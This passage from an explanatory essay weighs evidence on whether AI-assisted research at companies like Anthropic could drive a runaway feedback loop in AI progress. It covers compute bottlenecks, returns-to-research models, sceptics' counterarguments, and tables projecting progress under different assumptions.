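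Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated the speed-up from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. More than double is also far from tenfold, although it excludes agents' work other than coding and covers an earlier period.

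### The feedback loop and its weakest link

If AI speeds up research and research improves AI, progress might keep accelerating without further growth in hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each.

First in the loop, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a great deal of labour. Next, the labour has to produce research progress, which the compute available for experiments could limit. Finally, the research has to produce better models. Davidson considers this link slightly stronger than before because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

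The middle link deserves the closest look. Suppose testing an idea takes a researcher one week of thinking and coding, and then takes the company's computers a week to run. A researcher who works ten times as fast finishes in 1.1 weeks instead of two. No increase in thinking speed can ever bring the total below one week. Cotra's square-root model has no such limit, because there labour can substitute for experiments, for instance by choosing them better. The table compares how much faster research goes in the two models:

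| Speed-up of labour | Square-root model | One week of thinking, one of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 2.0 |

The two models give almost the same result at a twofold speed-up, but at a hundredfold speed-up one gives ten times the progress and the other gives twice the progress. Davidson takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against economists who expected a severe bottleneck from the start, but he thinks a later bottleneck is entirely possible. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck ahead, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted, so this is another conclusion that outsiders cannot check.

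Forethought, the research organisation that published Daniel Eth and Davidson's 2025 study of the question, proposed that better algorithms could get around the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same computers can run more experiments each month. But an experiment on a small model doesn't always show how a method will work in a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Identifying these requires large, expensive experiments.

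### When would the loop run away?

Economists measure the strength of this feedback loop by r, the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software multiplies its efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research, on fixed hardware, and the amount of research it does rises in proportion to its efficiency. If r is 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings occur in less than two years. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so growth keeps slowing. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

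No real process reaches infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even approaching it is harder than such models suggest. The key factor is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If every new model needs at least two months of training, there can be at most six generations a year, however capable each one is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero.

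### The sceptics and the replies

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up. Cotra makes the same point about ideas in the third step, but the two disagree about whether AI is doing more than offsetting the growing difficulty of finding them.

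A simple feedback model makes their positions comparable. Let f be the share of each gain in pace that comes back as a further gain. AI then multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − f), and the loop sustains itself when f reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an f between 0.1 and 0.2, which means AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. METR's figures imply a multiple of 1.7 and an f of about 0.4, which is much higher than Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop would need. This conversion is rough, and Naam used a more elaborate model, but it suggests that someone could accept METR's estimate in full and still doubt that an explosion is near. They would have to think that f will stop rising, although it has presumably risen from close to zero within a few years.

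Naam published the estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and has not been persuaded to change it since. The November comparison with OpenAI's and Google's records of real jobs, discussed earlier, supports a similar conclusion with different evidence. It also counts somewhat against METR's result, because METR limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks. If models are improving twice as fast only at work that a program or another model can grade, the feedback loop is weaker wherever research depends on judgment. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

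Ege Erdil is more sceptical about timing than about possibility. In Patel's November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Erdil and Matthew Barnett among the arguments that a shortage of compute could dampen any acceleration. Davidson replies to such arguments that labour has already doubled the pace at Anthropic without a matching acceleration in compute. This counts against a bottleneck that should already have appeared, but only weakly against one that appears at a hundredfold speed-up.

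Lambert (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting a year or more of rapid progress from AI-assisted research but no runaway acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026), by two METR researchers and seven other economists, lists shortages of data, training compute and experiments among those that could end an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much improvements in model capability speed up algorithmic progress, the same link that Anthropic's redactions cover.

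Companies could reduce this uncertainty without publishing their methods. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers divide their time, how companies divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to machines instead of people. They also suggest controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. Benchmarks can't replace this data, since most test software engineering and few test the ability to choose research ideas.

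### What each view implies for a trend line

A sceptic who expects compute to slow and the loop to stay weak should treat existing trend lines as too steep. Someone who expects the loop to strengthen should treat them as too shallow. Davidson allows for an outcome in between, in which full automation of AI research makes progress two to three times as fast but doesn't keep accelerating it. The table shows how far AI would get under each assumption, measured in years of progress at today's pace:

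| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows as in the example, and methods slow with it | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| The pace stays the same | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Automation raises the pace to 2.5 times in two years' time | 1 | 2 | 9.5 |
| The pace doubles every year | 1.4 | 4.3 | 45 |

Cotra's most extreme extrapolation is faster than the last row and reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As Mowshowitz warns, small differences in acceleration can shift such dates greatly.

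The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about two over one year and nearly 14 over five. A forecaster who misjudges the feedback loop can therefore be roughly right about late 2027, but mostly not about 2031. The one-year difference should still be visible. Given the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score would rise by about 9 points by the end of 2027 in the top row and about 20 in the bottom row.
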